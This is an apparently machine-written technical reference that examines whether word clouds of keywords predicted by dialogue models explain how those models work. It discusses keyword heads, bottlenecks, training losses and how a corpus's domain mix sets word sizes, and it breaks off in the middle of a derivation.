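# Word clouds of learned keywords as explanations of dialogue models

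## Word clouds, learned keywords and the question of use

A word cloud is a picture of a body of text in which the size of each word shows how often it occurs. Most word clouds describe documents such as survey answers, speeches or chat logs, but a researcher can also draw one from the workings of a machine-learning model if the model produces words as it runs. A dialogue model is a program that produces or selects the next turn of a conversation from the turns so far. Developers have trained several dialogue models to produce a handful of keywords before or alongside the reply. Anyone can run such a model over many conversations, count the keywords and draw them as a word cloud.

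Suppose a booking assistant of this kind handles restaurants, hotels and trains. Its developers run it over a few thousand conversations and draw the keywords as a word cloud, in which "restaurant" and "hotel" are large and "train" is small. They might conclude that the assistant relies on "restaurant" and "hotel" when it works out a reply. In that case, developers who want to repair bad hotel replies will search the model for whatever responds to "hotel". They could equally conclude that most people in the training conversations wanted a table or a room. The cloud would then tell them something about the data that they could have learned without a model, since almost any count of words from those conversations would look the same.

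### Corpus, domain and intermediate representation

A model's training corpus is the collection of text it learned from. The inspection corpus is the text researchers feed to the finished model to collect keywords for a word cloud. It may or may not contain the same conversations as the training corpus.

A domain is a subject area of conversation, such as restaurants, trains or hobbies. The domain mix of a corpus is the share of it that each domain takes up. Researchers often test booking systems on MultiWOZ, a corpus of about ten thousand written conversations. It covers several domains, and most of its conversations involve more than one.

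Vocabulary depends heavily on domain. *A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility* (2022) contains word clouds of the instructions that people wrote for phone apps. In the cloud for all fifteen app categories, "click", "search" and "show" are among the largest words. The clouds for individual categories include more specific words, such as "lesson", "math" and "history" for education, and "deal" and "cart" for shopping. Pooling the categories therefore favors general action words. These instructions are commands to apps, not conversation, but pooling could also affect a cloud of dialogue keywords. If one or two domains make up most of the corpus, the names of those domains can be the largest words.

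A dialogue model computes an intermediate representation between reading the conversation and writing the reply. This representation may consist of numbers, codes or words. Huang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable and Explainable Dialogue Generation via Explicit Action Learning*, illustrate the difference with a train booking from MultiWOZ. The user wants to leave Bishops Stortford on Wednesday. Some earlier systems would represent the assistant's next move as a row of zeros with a single one in it, which means nothing to a human reader. Huang and colleagues' system represents the same move as the words "option", "five", "request" and "time". The reply then reports five available trains and asks when the user would like to leave. The part of the model that writes the reply takes the keywords as input in a keyword bottleneck, but not in a design with a keyword head, which is an extra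 output layer.

### From keywords to a picture

Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023) describe the usual way to make a word cloud in *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*. They studied 87,957 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared through a browser extension. They removed web addresses, markup and numbers, put everything in lower case and split the text into words. They then dropped stop words, common words such as "and", "the" and "is", and reduced the rest to base forms, so that "booked" and "booking" would count as one word. Words that appear more often are set in larger type. In their cloud of the users' questions, "example", "case", "company" and "work" stand out.

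A word cloud of learned keywords differs only in its input, which is the set K_i of keywords that the model produced for each conversation i. The count c(w) of a word w is the number of conversations whose set K_i contains w, and the type size of w grows with c(w). This count reflects the word's marginal frequency, which is how often it occurs as a keyword across all contexts combined.

Several human choices shape a word cloud before anyone looks at it. One is the stop-word list, which does not catch everything. *Word Clouds as Common Voices* (2025), a study of interview transcripts, reports that an ordinary frequency cloud still gives prominence to conversational filler after filtering, and that it splits different phrasings of one idea into several small words. It proposes sizing each topic by the number of interviewees who raised it instead of by word counts. Another choice is the vocabulary.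 Huang and colleagues let their system pick keywords only from the dataset's annotations and task descriptions, so a cloud of its keywords would consist of booking terms however the model worked internally.

Counting keywords also discards the link between each keyword and the conversation that produced it. Suppose an inspection corpus holds 100 conversations, 60 about restaurants, 30 about hotels and 10 about trains. One assistant reads each conversation and produces the fitting keyword. Another ignores the conversation and draws one of the three keywords at random, with chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The second assistant will be right about 46 times in 100 (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46), but apart from chance variation, its word cloud will be the same as the first assistant's.

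### Common, encoded and used

People use the same word cloud to support three different claims: that a word is common in the data, that the model encodes it, and that the model uses it to produce the reply. But a model doesn't necessarily encode every common word or use every word it encodes.

A researcher can show that "restaurant" is common by counting words in the training corpus, without running a model. Clouds suit this purpose reasonably well, especially with numbers beside them. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) pairs a keyword cloud of chat logs with a table of topic counts, such as 25,421 for dialogue and scripted scenes and 1,083 for software operations and cloud computing, so readers can check their impressions against the figures. Such keywords reflect what people were talking about at the time. In Deng and colleagues' data, one topic from before April 2023 included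 the words "Russian" and "Ukrainian", while "messi" and "Korean" appeared instead in the following months. They connect the change with the news, and it could have happened without any change in ChatGPT.

Information is encoded if someone can read it off the representation. The usual test is to train a simple classifier that sees only the representation and compare its accuracy with a baseline that lacks the learning in question. *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision* (2022) gave a decision tree only the codes that the dialogue model had learned. The tree had to predict the domain and the system's action for MultiWOZ, and only the action for a smaller corpus, CamRest676. It beat both random guessing and always naming the most frequent class. A version with few branches, small enough to print, reached 73% on the actions in CamRest676. The comparison with the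 most frequent class matters most for the booking assistant. In the corpus of 60 restaurants, 30 hotels and 10 trains, a procedure that always answers "restaurant" is right 60% of the time, even if the representation encodes nothing.

A model uses information if changing that information changes its reply. Testing this requires an intervention, which means deliberately altering part of the model or its input and measuring the effect on the output. In *Generating Informative Dialogue Responses with Keywords-Guided Networks* (2020), the reply generator works from predicted keywords. When the researchers put in their own keywords, the model built its reply around them. This is fairly direct evidence that the model uses the keywords, though it comes from a few printed examples.

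A model can encode much more information than it uses. In *DialoGen* (2022), the reply generator receives some of the past utterances together with a context vector, a list of numbers that summarises the conversation. The researchers tested the effect of each input using BLEU-1, which measures how many of a reply's words also occur in human reference replies. Although the vector is trained to predict the words of the next reply, removing only the vector lowered the score from 49.13 to 48.93. Removing only the past utterances lowered it to 44.20. The researchers conclude that both inputs contribute and that the utterances have the stronger influence. The loss of 0.2 points does not show that the vector is empty, because the past utterances probably supply much of the same information. Something similar happened in the 2022 study with the decision tree. When the model also had attention, a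 mechanism that lets the generator look back at the conversation, it could bypass the learned codes, and the classifier that read those codes did worse.

A word's size in the cloud also has no fixed relation to how much the model uses it. The word "wheelchair" might come up in five hotel conversations out of a thousand and determine the reply in all five, yet it would be too small to notice in the cloud.

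### Describing a dataset and validating a result

Two published sets of word clouds show that how useful the clouds are depends on the claim they are meant to support. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released a corpus for training chat assistants, with 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly written by volunteers. An appendix contains 33 word clouds of the English part, one for each topic found by latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words into topics based on which words occur together. The team compared 40 such models and chose the number of topics with the highest coherence score. They conclude from the clouds that the topics vary widely, from biology, cooking and music to quantum physics.

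A count of words can support that conclusion, because the conclusion is about the words in the corpus. The clouds are still an imperfect description of it. "Use", "make" and "also" recur in many of the 33 clouds and don't help distinguish the topics. The clouds also omit the many Spanish messages. A small number of very active contributors wrote a significant proportion of the corpus, so the variety in the clouds partly comes from them. Kilcher and colleagues also trained models on the conversations, but they evaluated those models with benchmarks and didn't use the clouds.

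*Learning What Matters* (Chandhok, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts word clouds to a more demanding use, checking clusters of training data. Its method, PROGRESS, chooses the next training examples for a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It first sorts image-question pairs into clusters, 1,000 for one dataset and 200 for another. For each of six clusters, the researchers combined all the questions, removed stop words and drew a word cloud. The six have clear themes, including books, food and nutrition, Japanese text and programming. The researchers describe this as "validating the purity" of the clusters.

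A word cloud is poor evidence of a cluster's purity, the extent to which its questions are of a single kind. If 60% of the questions in a cluster concern food and the rest are spread over twenty other subjects, the food words are still the most frequent and the words for other subjects are too small to notice. Six clusters are also few out of hundreds, even if the researchers consider them representative. A better test would choose clusters at random, have people label a sample of questions from each, and report the share that fits the theme. The paper does have more relevant evidence from a comparison of clustering methods. Clusters built from images and questions together have members that are more alike, and differ more from one another, than clusters built from either alone.

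The clusters come from two ready-made networks, one for images and one for text, which PROGRESS leaves unchanged. Even perfectly pure clusters would show how those two networks group the questions, but not what the vision-language model has encoded, let alone what it uses.

### How much direct evidence there is

There is little direct evidence on word clouds of learned dialogue keywords. At least up to 2025, no dialogue paper appears to print such a cloud and discuss the domain mix alongside it. Much of the case therefore has to rest on closely related work, in which researchers interpret a model from lists of its top words or from a few typical examples.

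*Retrieval-Free Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Response Generation with Adapters* (2021) comes closest because it reports both keywords and the mix of topics in its training data, although the keywords belong to topic clusters and not to replies. The researchers divided a corpus of conversations into 4, 8 or 16 clusters and listed keywords for each. One cluster dominated the training data at every setting, which they attributed to the nature of the dataset. Using more clusters evened out the shares but left some clusters with too little text to train on.

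*Atom Responding Machine for Dialog Generation* (2019) lists keywords for learned parts of a dialogue model, which the researchers call atom-mechanisms. After removing some stop words, they kept a word for a mechanism if it had a more than 50% chance of appearing in the reply when that mechanism was active. Some lists were full of question words, and the replies from those mechanisms tended to be questions. The researchers conjecture that choosing mechanisms could control the style of a reply, but leave testing this for later. Their threshold improves on a raw count because it ties each word to a mechanism, but a word that occurs in most replies would pass it for nearly every mechanism.

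Frequency can affect a word list in other ways. *Piecewise Latent Variables for Neural Variational Text Processing* (2016) covers both dialogue and document models. For one document model, the ten words nearest to "space" included "flight", "mission" and "launch". A more flexible model also returned "area", "form" and "scale". The researchers interpret this to mean that the simpler model had picked up only the most frequent meaning of "space".

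In *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation* (2018), two experts named each learned code after reading five random utterances assigned to it. Five crowd workers then judged whether five other utterances with the same code fitted the name. This guards against names that suit only the examples the experts saw, but it does not test whether the code affects the reply.

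The most recent related method is a keyword head, an extra output layer in *BoK* (Dey and Desarkar, 2025). The paper prints the eight word pieces that this layer ranks highest at each turn and proposes using them to interpret the context vector. In a sample conversation from Persona-Chat, a corpus in which speakers play people with short personal profiles, the predictions include "soccer" and "school" just before the model writes that it used to play soccer in high school. These predictions seem to respond to the context. The word "love" is among the top eight at all four turns, and the model's reply contains it at two of them. In a cloud over many such conversations, "love" would probably be large. The model might use the word as a cue when it talks about hobbies, or the word might rank high because people with profiles full of likes and pastimes say it often.

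## How dialogue models are trained to produce keywords

The reply generator takes the keywords as input in a model with a keyword bottleneck, but not in one with a keyword head. What a word cloud of the keywords can reveal about a model's replies depends on this difference. Readers can't tell from the cloud alone which kind of model produced it, because both kinds can produce the same keywords for the same conversation.

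Dialogue corpora rarely come with keywords marked, so developers run a keyword extraction program on the real replies and treat its output as the correct answer. The model learns to use the conversation so far to predict which keywords the program would find in the next reply.

### The bag-of-words loss

The keyword head developed from a fix for a training problem. In *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017) wanted a dialogue model to give varied replies to the same conversation. Their model draws a latent variable, a list of partly random numbers meant to represent the speaker's intent, and feeds it to the reply generator. Such generators tend not to use the latent variable, probably because they can predict each word fairly well from the words before it.

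To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues added a second task. An extra layer had to predict the words of the reply as a bag of words, meaning a collection without any order. This layer can't lean on the preceding words of the reply, so the information has to come from the latent variable and the conversation. The layer gives each word j in the vocabulary a score f_j, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The bag-of-words loss is

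L_BoW = −Σ_x log [ exp(f_x) / Σ_j exp(f_j) ]

where x runs over the words of the real reply. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. This one is small when the words of the real reply have high probabilities.

Using Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text, the researchers measured how much information the latent variable carried. Their measure, the KL cost, is close to zero if the generator ignores the variable. It was 0.05 after ordinary training and 7.41 with the bag-of-words loss, so the loss did make the variable carry information. But the model used the predicted words only to calculate this loss, and the generator never received them.

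The same paper also describes a version of the model that predicts a dialogue act, a label such as "statement" or "yes-answer" for what the reply does, and gives that label to the generator as input. A cloud of these labels would show something the generator receives, unlike a cloud of the words in the predicted bags.

### The bag-of-keywords loss

Dey and Desarkar kept the extra layer but trained it to predict only the keywords of the reply, using a bag-of-keywords (BoK) loss. They argue that most conversations allow many good replies, and that a model trained to predict every word of the one recorded reply picks up incidental patterns in the training data. Many of those words are also stop words, which the model learns anyway when it is trained to generate sentences.

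The labels come from YAKE, a program that ranks the words in a text by statistical features of the text itself and needs no training examples. From "What would the roses cost me?" it extracts "roses" and "cost". The researchers join the ranked keywords into one string, split the string into tokens (the words and word pieces the model works with) and keep at most the first eight. If YAKE finds no keywords, the label is a special token, so the model learns to predict that token for generic replies.

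At turn t, the keyword layer reads the context vector φ_t. This is the state of the model's final layer at the marker that opens the reply. A single feed-forward layer (FFNN) followed by softmax gives each token w in the vocabulary a probability α_t(w):

α_t = softmax(FFNN(φ_t))

With K_t as the set of keyword tokens in the real reply, the keyword loss is

L_BoK = −Σ_{w in K_t} log α_t(w)

and training minimises

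L = L_LM + λ · L_BoK

Here L_LM is the language-modelling loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the next token of the real reply. The number λ sets the weight of the keyword task. If K_t contained every token of the reply, the second formula would be the bag-of-words loss.

Suppose the layer gives "roses" a probability of 0.2 and "cost" 0.1, and each is a single token. The keyword loss is then 1.61 + 2.30 = 3.91, and with λ at 0.3 it adds 1.17 to the total. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one keyword leaves less for the others. The lowest possible keyword loss for this reply is therefore 1.39, when each word has a probability of 0.5. When the conversation gives few clues to the keywords, the layer keeps its average loss lowest by giving higher probabilities to words that are common among keywords in general. This is one way the domain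 mix can affect the keyword lists.

Dey and Desarkar tested the BoK loss on T5 and DialoGPT, two models of about 770 million parameters each, using Persona-Chat and DailyDialog, a corpus of everyday conversations. They set λ to 0.1 for T5 and 0.3 for DialoGPT. BLEU-4 measures overlap with human reference replies in runs of up to four words. On DailyDialog, T5 had a BLEU-4 score of 12.05 with no extra loss, 12.75 with the bag-of-words loss and 13.24 with the BoK loss, while DialoGPT scored 11.68, 11.82 and 14.92. The bag-of-words loss stayed slightly ahead for both models on single-word overlap, as expected from a loss that rewards every word.

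The large gain for DialoGPT depends heavily on λ. The model scored 11.64 at λ = 0.2, slightly below the bag-of-words version, and 14.92 at 0.3. Each figure comes from a single training run with a fixed random seed, so the difference may partly be luck. Human judges also preferred the BoK version, but by modest margins. On DailyDialog, the DialoGPT version with BoK won 46% of comparisons and lost 34%, or 23 against 17 out of 50 conversations. The other three comparisons favoured BoK by four to six percentage points. The BoK loss probably improves replies somewhat.

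Weaker evidence suggests that BoK also reduces dependence on the training data. Dey and Desarkar used the trained models to score replies and compared the scores with human ratings. On DailyDialog conversations, which resemble the training data, the bag-of-words version agreed better with the human ratings (an absolute correlation of 0.42, against 0.37 for BoK). On FED, a different and harder set, both correlations were low, but the BoK version's was higher (0.14, against 0.05).

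Better replies don't make the keyword list a better explanation, because the extra loss changes the whole model during training and could improve the replies even if nobody looked at the list.

### Two printed conversations

The paper supports its claim about interpretability with examples. In one, a customer wants flowers for his wife and asks what the roses would cost. DialoGPT's keyword layer gives "dozen" a probability of 0.76, while the next most likely keyword, "price", gets 0.01. Nobody in the conversation has mentioned a dozen, so the model must have learned the association in training. Its reply quotes 20 dollars per dozen and calls this a good deal.

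For the same turn, the model trained with the bag-of-words loss ranks a full stop first at 0.12, "each" second at 0.10, and "dozen" much lower at 0.03. The BoK list is much easier to read, mostly because YAKE had already removed stop words and punctuation from the training labels, so its readability is little evidence of how the model works.

One turn earlier, the florist suggests red roses, and the customer's generated reply is "no, i don't like red roses at all". The eight most probable tokens include "red" and pieces of "roses", which match the subject of the reply, but they also include "sounds" and "good", which would lead a reader to expect the customer to agree.

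In the Persona-Chat conversation, "sports" matches the replies even less well than "love". It appears in three of the four lists but in none of the replies. Dey and Desarkar point out that a list can match a reply in theme even where the words differ. For example, the list before a reply about lifting weights contains "gym". This standard is easy to meet, because the same list also contains "work", "watch", "love" and "sports", and at least one of its words would suit almost anything this speaker might talk about. The model also receives the speaker's profile as input. At the last turn, the profile mentions soccer, sports, college and high school. The predicted words include all of these, and the reply almost copies a sentence of the profile. The list and the reply can therefore agree because both repeat the profile.

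The paper prints keyword lists for single turns but no word clouds. A cloud would combine such lists over thousands of turns, and the size of each word would depend on how they were combined. If every appearance in a top-eight list counts once, the largest items in the flower-shop conversation are "red" and the fragment "es", with three appearances each. "Dozen" has two, the same as "expensive", which appears in none of the replies. If the printed probabilities are added instead, "dozen" leads with 0.87, while "red" has 0.27 and "expensive" only 0.08. The designer of a cloud would also have to decide whether to rejoin word pieces and whether to show the "no keywords" token, which could be very large in a corpus full of small talk.

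### Why agreement with the reply does not show use

In these examples, many predicted keywords appear in the reply. The keyword layer and the reply generator work separately from the same context vector, so the model does not choose keywords first and then write a sentence around them. If the vector encodes a question about the price of roses, the keyword layer can predict "dozen" and the generator can write "dozen" without either affecting the other. If the keyword layer were deleted after training, the model would still write the same reply.

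The keywords are less closely connected to the reply than the shared vector suggests, because the generator uses that vector directly only for the reply's first token. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind both T5 and DialoGPT, the final-layer state at one position directly determines only the next token. Later tokens depend on the earlier layers and on the text itself.

A good keyword list can still show that the context vector encodes something about the coming reply, which is close to what Dey and Desarkar propose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction between encoded and used information to probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a model's internal state. A keyword head is a probe that developers train together with the model. This makes it slightly problematic as evidence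 even of encoding, because the keyword loss itself pushes the information into the vector. A model trained without that loss might encode less of the information and still write similar replies.

### Generators that receive the keywords

A model with a keyword bottleneck predicts keywords and then uses them to write its reply. *Generating Informative Dialogue Responses with Keywords-Guided Networks*, from 2020, describes one such system, called KW-Seq2Seq. A context encoder turns the conversation into a series of vectors, and a keyword decoder uses them to write a list of keywords, one at a time. A keyword encoder then turns the keywords into vectors, and a response decoder writes the reply from both the keyword vectors and the context vectors.

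The word "bottleneck" is a little too strong, because the response decoder can also access the conversation directly and nothing in the architecture forces it to use the keywords.

For training labels, the researchers take the 30% of tokens in each reply with the highest TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. Because this share is fixed, even a dull reply is assigned keywords, whereas the BoK loss has a "no keywords" token. The fixed share also lets in function words, so a cloud of these keywords would need its own stop-word list. For a conversation about a picnic, for example, the model predicts "we", "plan", "forest", "suburb", "there", "river" and "fishing", and writes a reply that contains all seven.

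The total loss adds a keyword loss and a reply loss with equal weights. The researchers noticed that the response decoder did not always make good use of the keywords it received, so they compared three ways of training it. The first always gave the decoder the model's own predicted keywords, and the second always gave it the true keywords, taken from the real reply. The third, which they call cosine annealing, starts with the true keywords and gradually replaces them with predicted ones. The table shows how closely the predicted keywords matched the true ones (F1, where 1 is a perfect match), what share of the predicted keywords appeared in the model's reply, and the BLEU-4 score.

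| Keywords supplied in training | Match with true keywords (F1) | Share that appears in the reply | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicted | 0.151 | 0.402 | 27.40 |
| Always true | 0.150 | 0.955 | 12.34 |
| True at first, then predicted | 0.307 | 0.866 | 30.36 |

All three rows use the same architecture, but the share of keywords that reach the reply ranges from 40% to 96%. A decoder trained only on unreliable keywords apparently learns to rely mainly on the conversation. A decoder trained only on true keywords copies nearly all the keywords it receives, including wrong ones when the model has to predict them itself, and its replies are poor. Even when a generator receives keywords, how much it depends on them is a result of training and has to be measured.

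The share in the third column measures only the overlap between the keyword list and the reply. Some of the 40% in the first row could arise even if the model didn't use the keywords, since the conversation influences both the list and the reply. Putting in other keywords by hand is a better test of whether the model uses them. In one of the printed examples, a predicted keyword is missing from the reply. A hotel guest asks for wake-up calls at 7 and 7:15, and the model predicts "fifteen" among its keywords, but the reply promises a call "at 7 : 00 pm and again".

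### Codes that people name afterwards

Some systems of the same period use codes instead of words as the step between the conversation and the reply. People name the codes later, and a cloud could show those names. *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation* (2018) introduced two methods for learning such codes, DI-VAE and DI-VST. In the version that people named, each utterance gets three digits, so "How are you?" might become 1-4-2. Each digit has five possible values, which allows at most 125 codes.

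A recognition network assigns the code from the utterance alone. The researchers excluded the rest of the conversation so that a code would mean the same thing wherever it appeared. In DI-VAE, a second network is trained to reconstruct the utterance from its code. In DI-VST, it is trained to predict the utterances before and after. DI-VAE therefore tends to group sentences by their wording, and DI-VST by the situations in which people say them.

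The usual training objective for such models works against informative codes. It contains a penalty that, averaged over the data, splits into two parts:

I(Z, X) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Training an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) penalises two quantities. The first is the mutual information, which measures how much the codes reveal about the sentences. The second is the difference between how often the model uses each code, q(z), and a distribution p(z) fixed in advance. Penalising mutual information discourages the model from encoding anything, so DI-VAE drops that penalty and keeps the other. On Penn Treebank, this raised the mutual information to 1.18, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary version trained with an added bag-of-words loss.

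The researchers chose a p(z) that gives every code the same frequency, so training pushes the model to use all codes about equally often. As a result, they expect common kinds of utterance to be spread over several codes. A cloud of raw codes would then have items of similar size whatever the corpus contained. Once people name the codes, several may get the same name, such as "requests", and the common kinds of utterance become large again. The sizes in that cloud would depend on the corpus and on how finely the people naming the codes distinguished between them.

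The names experts gave the codes fitted fairly well on a corpus of conversations about navigation, weather and scheduling. When crowd workers checked these names against new utterances, the match rate was 71.3% for DI-VAE and 74.9% for DI-VST. The researchers mixed in utterances from elsewhere to catch workers who ticked everything. They also compared the codes with existing labels on Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations, using a score that reaches 1 if every code contains only one class. DI-VAE scored 0.48 for dialogue acts and 0.08 for topics. At least in that corpus, the codes reflected what an utterance was doing much more than its subject, so it would be a mistake to read a word cloud of them as showing domains.

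Another network selects a code based on the conversation, and the generator uses both to generate a reply. To test whether the replies matched their codes, the researchers ran the recognition network on them. With DI-VAE, it recovered the intended code from 93.5% of replies on the navigation, weather and scheduling corpus and 84.7% on Switchboard. With DI-VST, the figure for Switchboard was 57.3%. An additional loss that penalises mismatches raised all three figures. The test is somewhat circular, because the recognition network also defines the codes.

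A printed example is stronger evidence that the model uses the codes. The user asks where a friend lives. Under a code that the experts named as giving location information, the model answers with Tom's address. Under a code for giving user information, it answers with the user's own home address. The conversation is identical in both cases, so the code must have changed the answer.

### Weights on the words of the conversation

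A cloud can also take its words from the conversation itself, if the model assigns each word a weight. *Toward Interpretability of Dual-Encoder Models for Dialogue Response Suggestions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) does this for a dual encoder, a model that picks its reply from a list of candidates. One encoder turns the conversation into vectors and another does the same for each candidate. The paper's attentive version compares every word of the conversation with every word of the candidate and gives high weights to words that closely match a word on the other side. It then sums the weighted word vectors on each side and multiplies the two sums to get the candidate's score.

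The model uses these weights to select its reply, unlike the output of a keyword head. But a weight may not reflect the word it is printed on, because the encoder has already mixed information from the whole sentence into each word's vector. The researchers cite a finding that a word's vector keeps about half of the original word's information after one transformer layer and 7.5% after ten. A high weight on "friends" might therefore reflect the words around it. To counter this, the researchers use a shortcut that adds the original word vectors back in before the weighting.

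The researchers also warn that the model can give words high weights merely because they are frequent in the training data. To counter this, they added a penalty that reduces what the low-weighted words reveal about the correct reply. On Persona-Chat, where the model chooses among 20 candidate replies, the penalty raised the share of correct first choices from 35.8% to 38.0%. On a corpus of technical-support chats, the share rose only from 15.9% to 16.0%. For that corpus, the researchers also added the logarithm of each reply's training frequency to its score. A reply's frequency therefore directly influenced whether the model chose it, which a picture of the word weights would not have shown.

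The only evidence that the weights explain anything is one visualised conversation about a person whose friends treat them unfairly. The researchers list words that a person would intuitively pick, including "nerd", "friends" and "math", and prefer the version of the model that highlights such words over one that highlights "excelling". A visualisation can do well in this comparison by matching expectations, even if the model did not rely on the highlighted words. They left a more rigorous evaluation to future work.

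### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

These systems are small and mostly old by current standards. The large language models behind today's chat assistants usually write a reply token by token, without a separate keyword list. However, some models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3, are trained with extra heads that closely resemble the keyword head and predict tokens further ahead than the next one.

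In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used a bag-of-words target, training an extra head to predict which tokens will occur anywhere in a window of up to 100 tokens ahead. The loss can use TF-IDF to give rare tokens more weight. Each token gets its own yes-or-no probability, whereas in the BoK loss the probabilities must sum to 1. In tests on small artificial problems, the researchers discarded the head before the model produced its answers.

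The results at 8 billion parameters were mixed. With the 100-token window, the model solved 71.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 67.8% for a model whose extra head predicted a single future token and 71.6% for one with no extra head. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the bag-of-words version scored 66.2%, compared with 71.8% for the model without an extra head. The researchers think that a bag of words contains too much that is irrelevant or impossible to predict. Their preferred method replaces it with a vector from a second model that reads the text backwards. That version did better on most tests, but the vector contains no words to display in a word cloud.

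Two related papers use similar objectives to make training more efficient rather than to explain the model. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling (2025)* trains a head to rank tokens by how soon they will appear, and removes it before the model is used. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition (2026)* explores predicting the next group of tokens as an unordered bag.

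Keyword bottlenecks are still used in specialised dialogue systems. *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (Li, Li and Kong, 2026) describes one for conversations that the system must steer towards a target, such as recommending a particular song. The system predicts intent keywords for the next few turns, each made up of an action and a topic, for example "Play Music" with the title of a piece. It merges the keyword vectors by taking the largest value in each position, then passes the result to the generator, a T5 model, together with the conversation. A cloud of the separate keywords would therefore not show exactly what the generator receives.

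On DuRecDial 2.0, a corpus of recommendation dialogues, the system missed its target in 19.8% of cases in familiar domains, compared with 21.3% for plain T5. In unfamiliar domains it missed 23.7%, compared with 22.1% for plain T5, although it did better than plain T5 in unfamiliar domains on the older DuRecDial corpus. The full system also uses the speaker's profile and background knowledge to shift the probabilities of words, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the keywords. When the researchers simply prompted Qwen, a general language model with 32 billion parameters, it missed the target in only 3.8% of cases, so large models can evidently steer a conversation without a trained keyword step. Qwen's wording was much further from the reference replies, however.

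*TopK Language Models (2025)* builds language models with a modern counterpart to learned codes, internal units that people can name from the text that activates them. When the researchers amplified a unit associated with work and gave the model the opening "Once upon a time", it wrote markedly more about work. They picked units that already responded to a narrow range of text, so the result shows that some named units affect the output, but not how many do.

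Steerling-8B, a language model that Madsen and colleagues released in 2026, has a layer of named concepts just before its output. The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that an automatic pipeline extracted from documents. The model scores each possible next token by adding up an exact, known contribution from every concept and a further contribution from information that the concepts don't cover. The researchers report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

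With such a model, one could size each concept in the word cloud by its total contribution to the output scores instead of by how often it occurs. This would show which concepts the model uses much better than any count of predicted keywords. Concepts from common domains would still tend to appear larger, because their contributions would be summed over more text, and the cloud would omit whatever passed through the unnamed part of the model.

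## How the training data's mix of domains sets the size of the words

A keyword's size in a word cloud depends on how often people use it within its domain, multiplied by that domain's share of the corpus. Readers therefore can't tell from the cloud alone whether a keyword is large because it is common in its domain or because its domain takes up much of the corpus.

### A word cloud as a mixture

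Let p(d) be the share of all keywords that come from domain d, and let p(k | d) be the share of that domain's keywords that are the word k. The frequency of k in the whole corpus is then a mixture, an average over the domains weighted by their shares:

p(k) = Σ_d p(d) · p(k | d)

Suppose restaurants supply 60% of the keywords in a corpus and trains supply 10%. "Cheap" makes up 5% of the restaurant keywords, "platform" makes up 20% of the train keywords, and neither word occurs in any other domain. Overall, "cheap" makes up 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% of the keywords and "platform" makes up 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so "cheap" is larger in the cloud, although "platform" is four times as common within its own domain. If the two domains swapped shares, "platform" would rise to 12% and "cheap" would fall to 0.5%, even if people talked about restaurants and trains as before.

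A larger p(d) enlarges every word that occurs only in domain d by the same factor. Two such words therefore keep their relative sizes under any mix, so comparing words within a domain is safer than comparing them across domains. The mix doesn't affect the size of a word that is equally common in every domain. If "book" makes up 4% of the keywords in each domain, it also makes up 4% of the keywords in the whole corpus, and in the original corpus it would be larger than both "cheap" and "platform".

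### The mix in MultiWOZ

In *Improving Limited Labeled Dialogue State Tracking with Self-Supervision*, Wu, Hoi and Xiong (2020) counted the MultiWOZ training conversations that involve each of five domains. They left out the hospital and police domains, which have very few conversations. They also drew small random samples to imitate a shortage of labelled data, and the last column gives the counts for the smallest sample.

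| Domain | Training conversations | Share of all 8,420 | In a sample of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 3,813 | 45% | 36 |
| Hotel | 3,381 | 40% | 33 |
| Train | 3,103 | 37% | 35 |
| Attraction | 2,717 | 32% | 29 |
| Taxi | 1,654 | 20% | 11 |

The shares add up to 174% because many conversations span several domains. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the user asks for a nightclub, then a taxi to get there, then a two-star hotel with parking. If a model named the domains of every conversation correctly, "restaurant" would appear 2.3 times as often as "taxi" in the counts behind its cloud. These proportions alone would be enough to produce the cloud of the booking assistant imagined at the start of this reference, with its large "restaurant" and "hotel" and smaller "train".

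Chance also affects the mix of domains in a small corpus. In the sample of 84 conversations, trains become more common than hotels, and only 13% of conversations involve a taxi, compared with 20% in the full set. A word cloud made from the sample would therefore show taxi words about a third smaller.

The mix also depends on whether one counts conversations or single utterances. Costa, Viana and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Fully Unsupervised Framework for Intent Induction in Customer Support Dialogues*, counted utterances in MultiWOZ. A "general" category of greetings, thanks and goodbyes came first, followed by the booking domains in the order trains, restaurants, hotels, attractions and taxis. Conversations average 15.39 turns if they cover several domains and 8.93 if they cover one.

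A keyword head makes a prediction at every turn, so its cloud would reflect the count by utterance more closely. Researchers could get a larger "restaurant" or a larger "train" from the same conversations, depending on whether they count each keyword once per conversation or once per turn. The general utterances could outweigh both. Costa and colleagues removed them before grouping the utterances by meaning, because identical sentences were so frequent that they might have formed their own groups.

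### Why summed predictions match the corpus counts

A keyword head learns these proportions during training, and a short calculation shows how closely its predictions must follow them. The head gives each word v a score at turn t:

f_t(v) = W_v · φ_t + b_v

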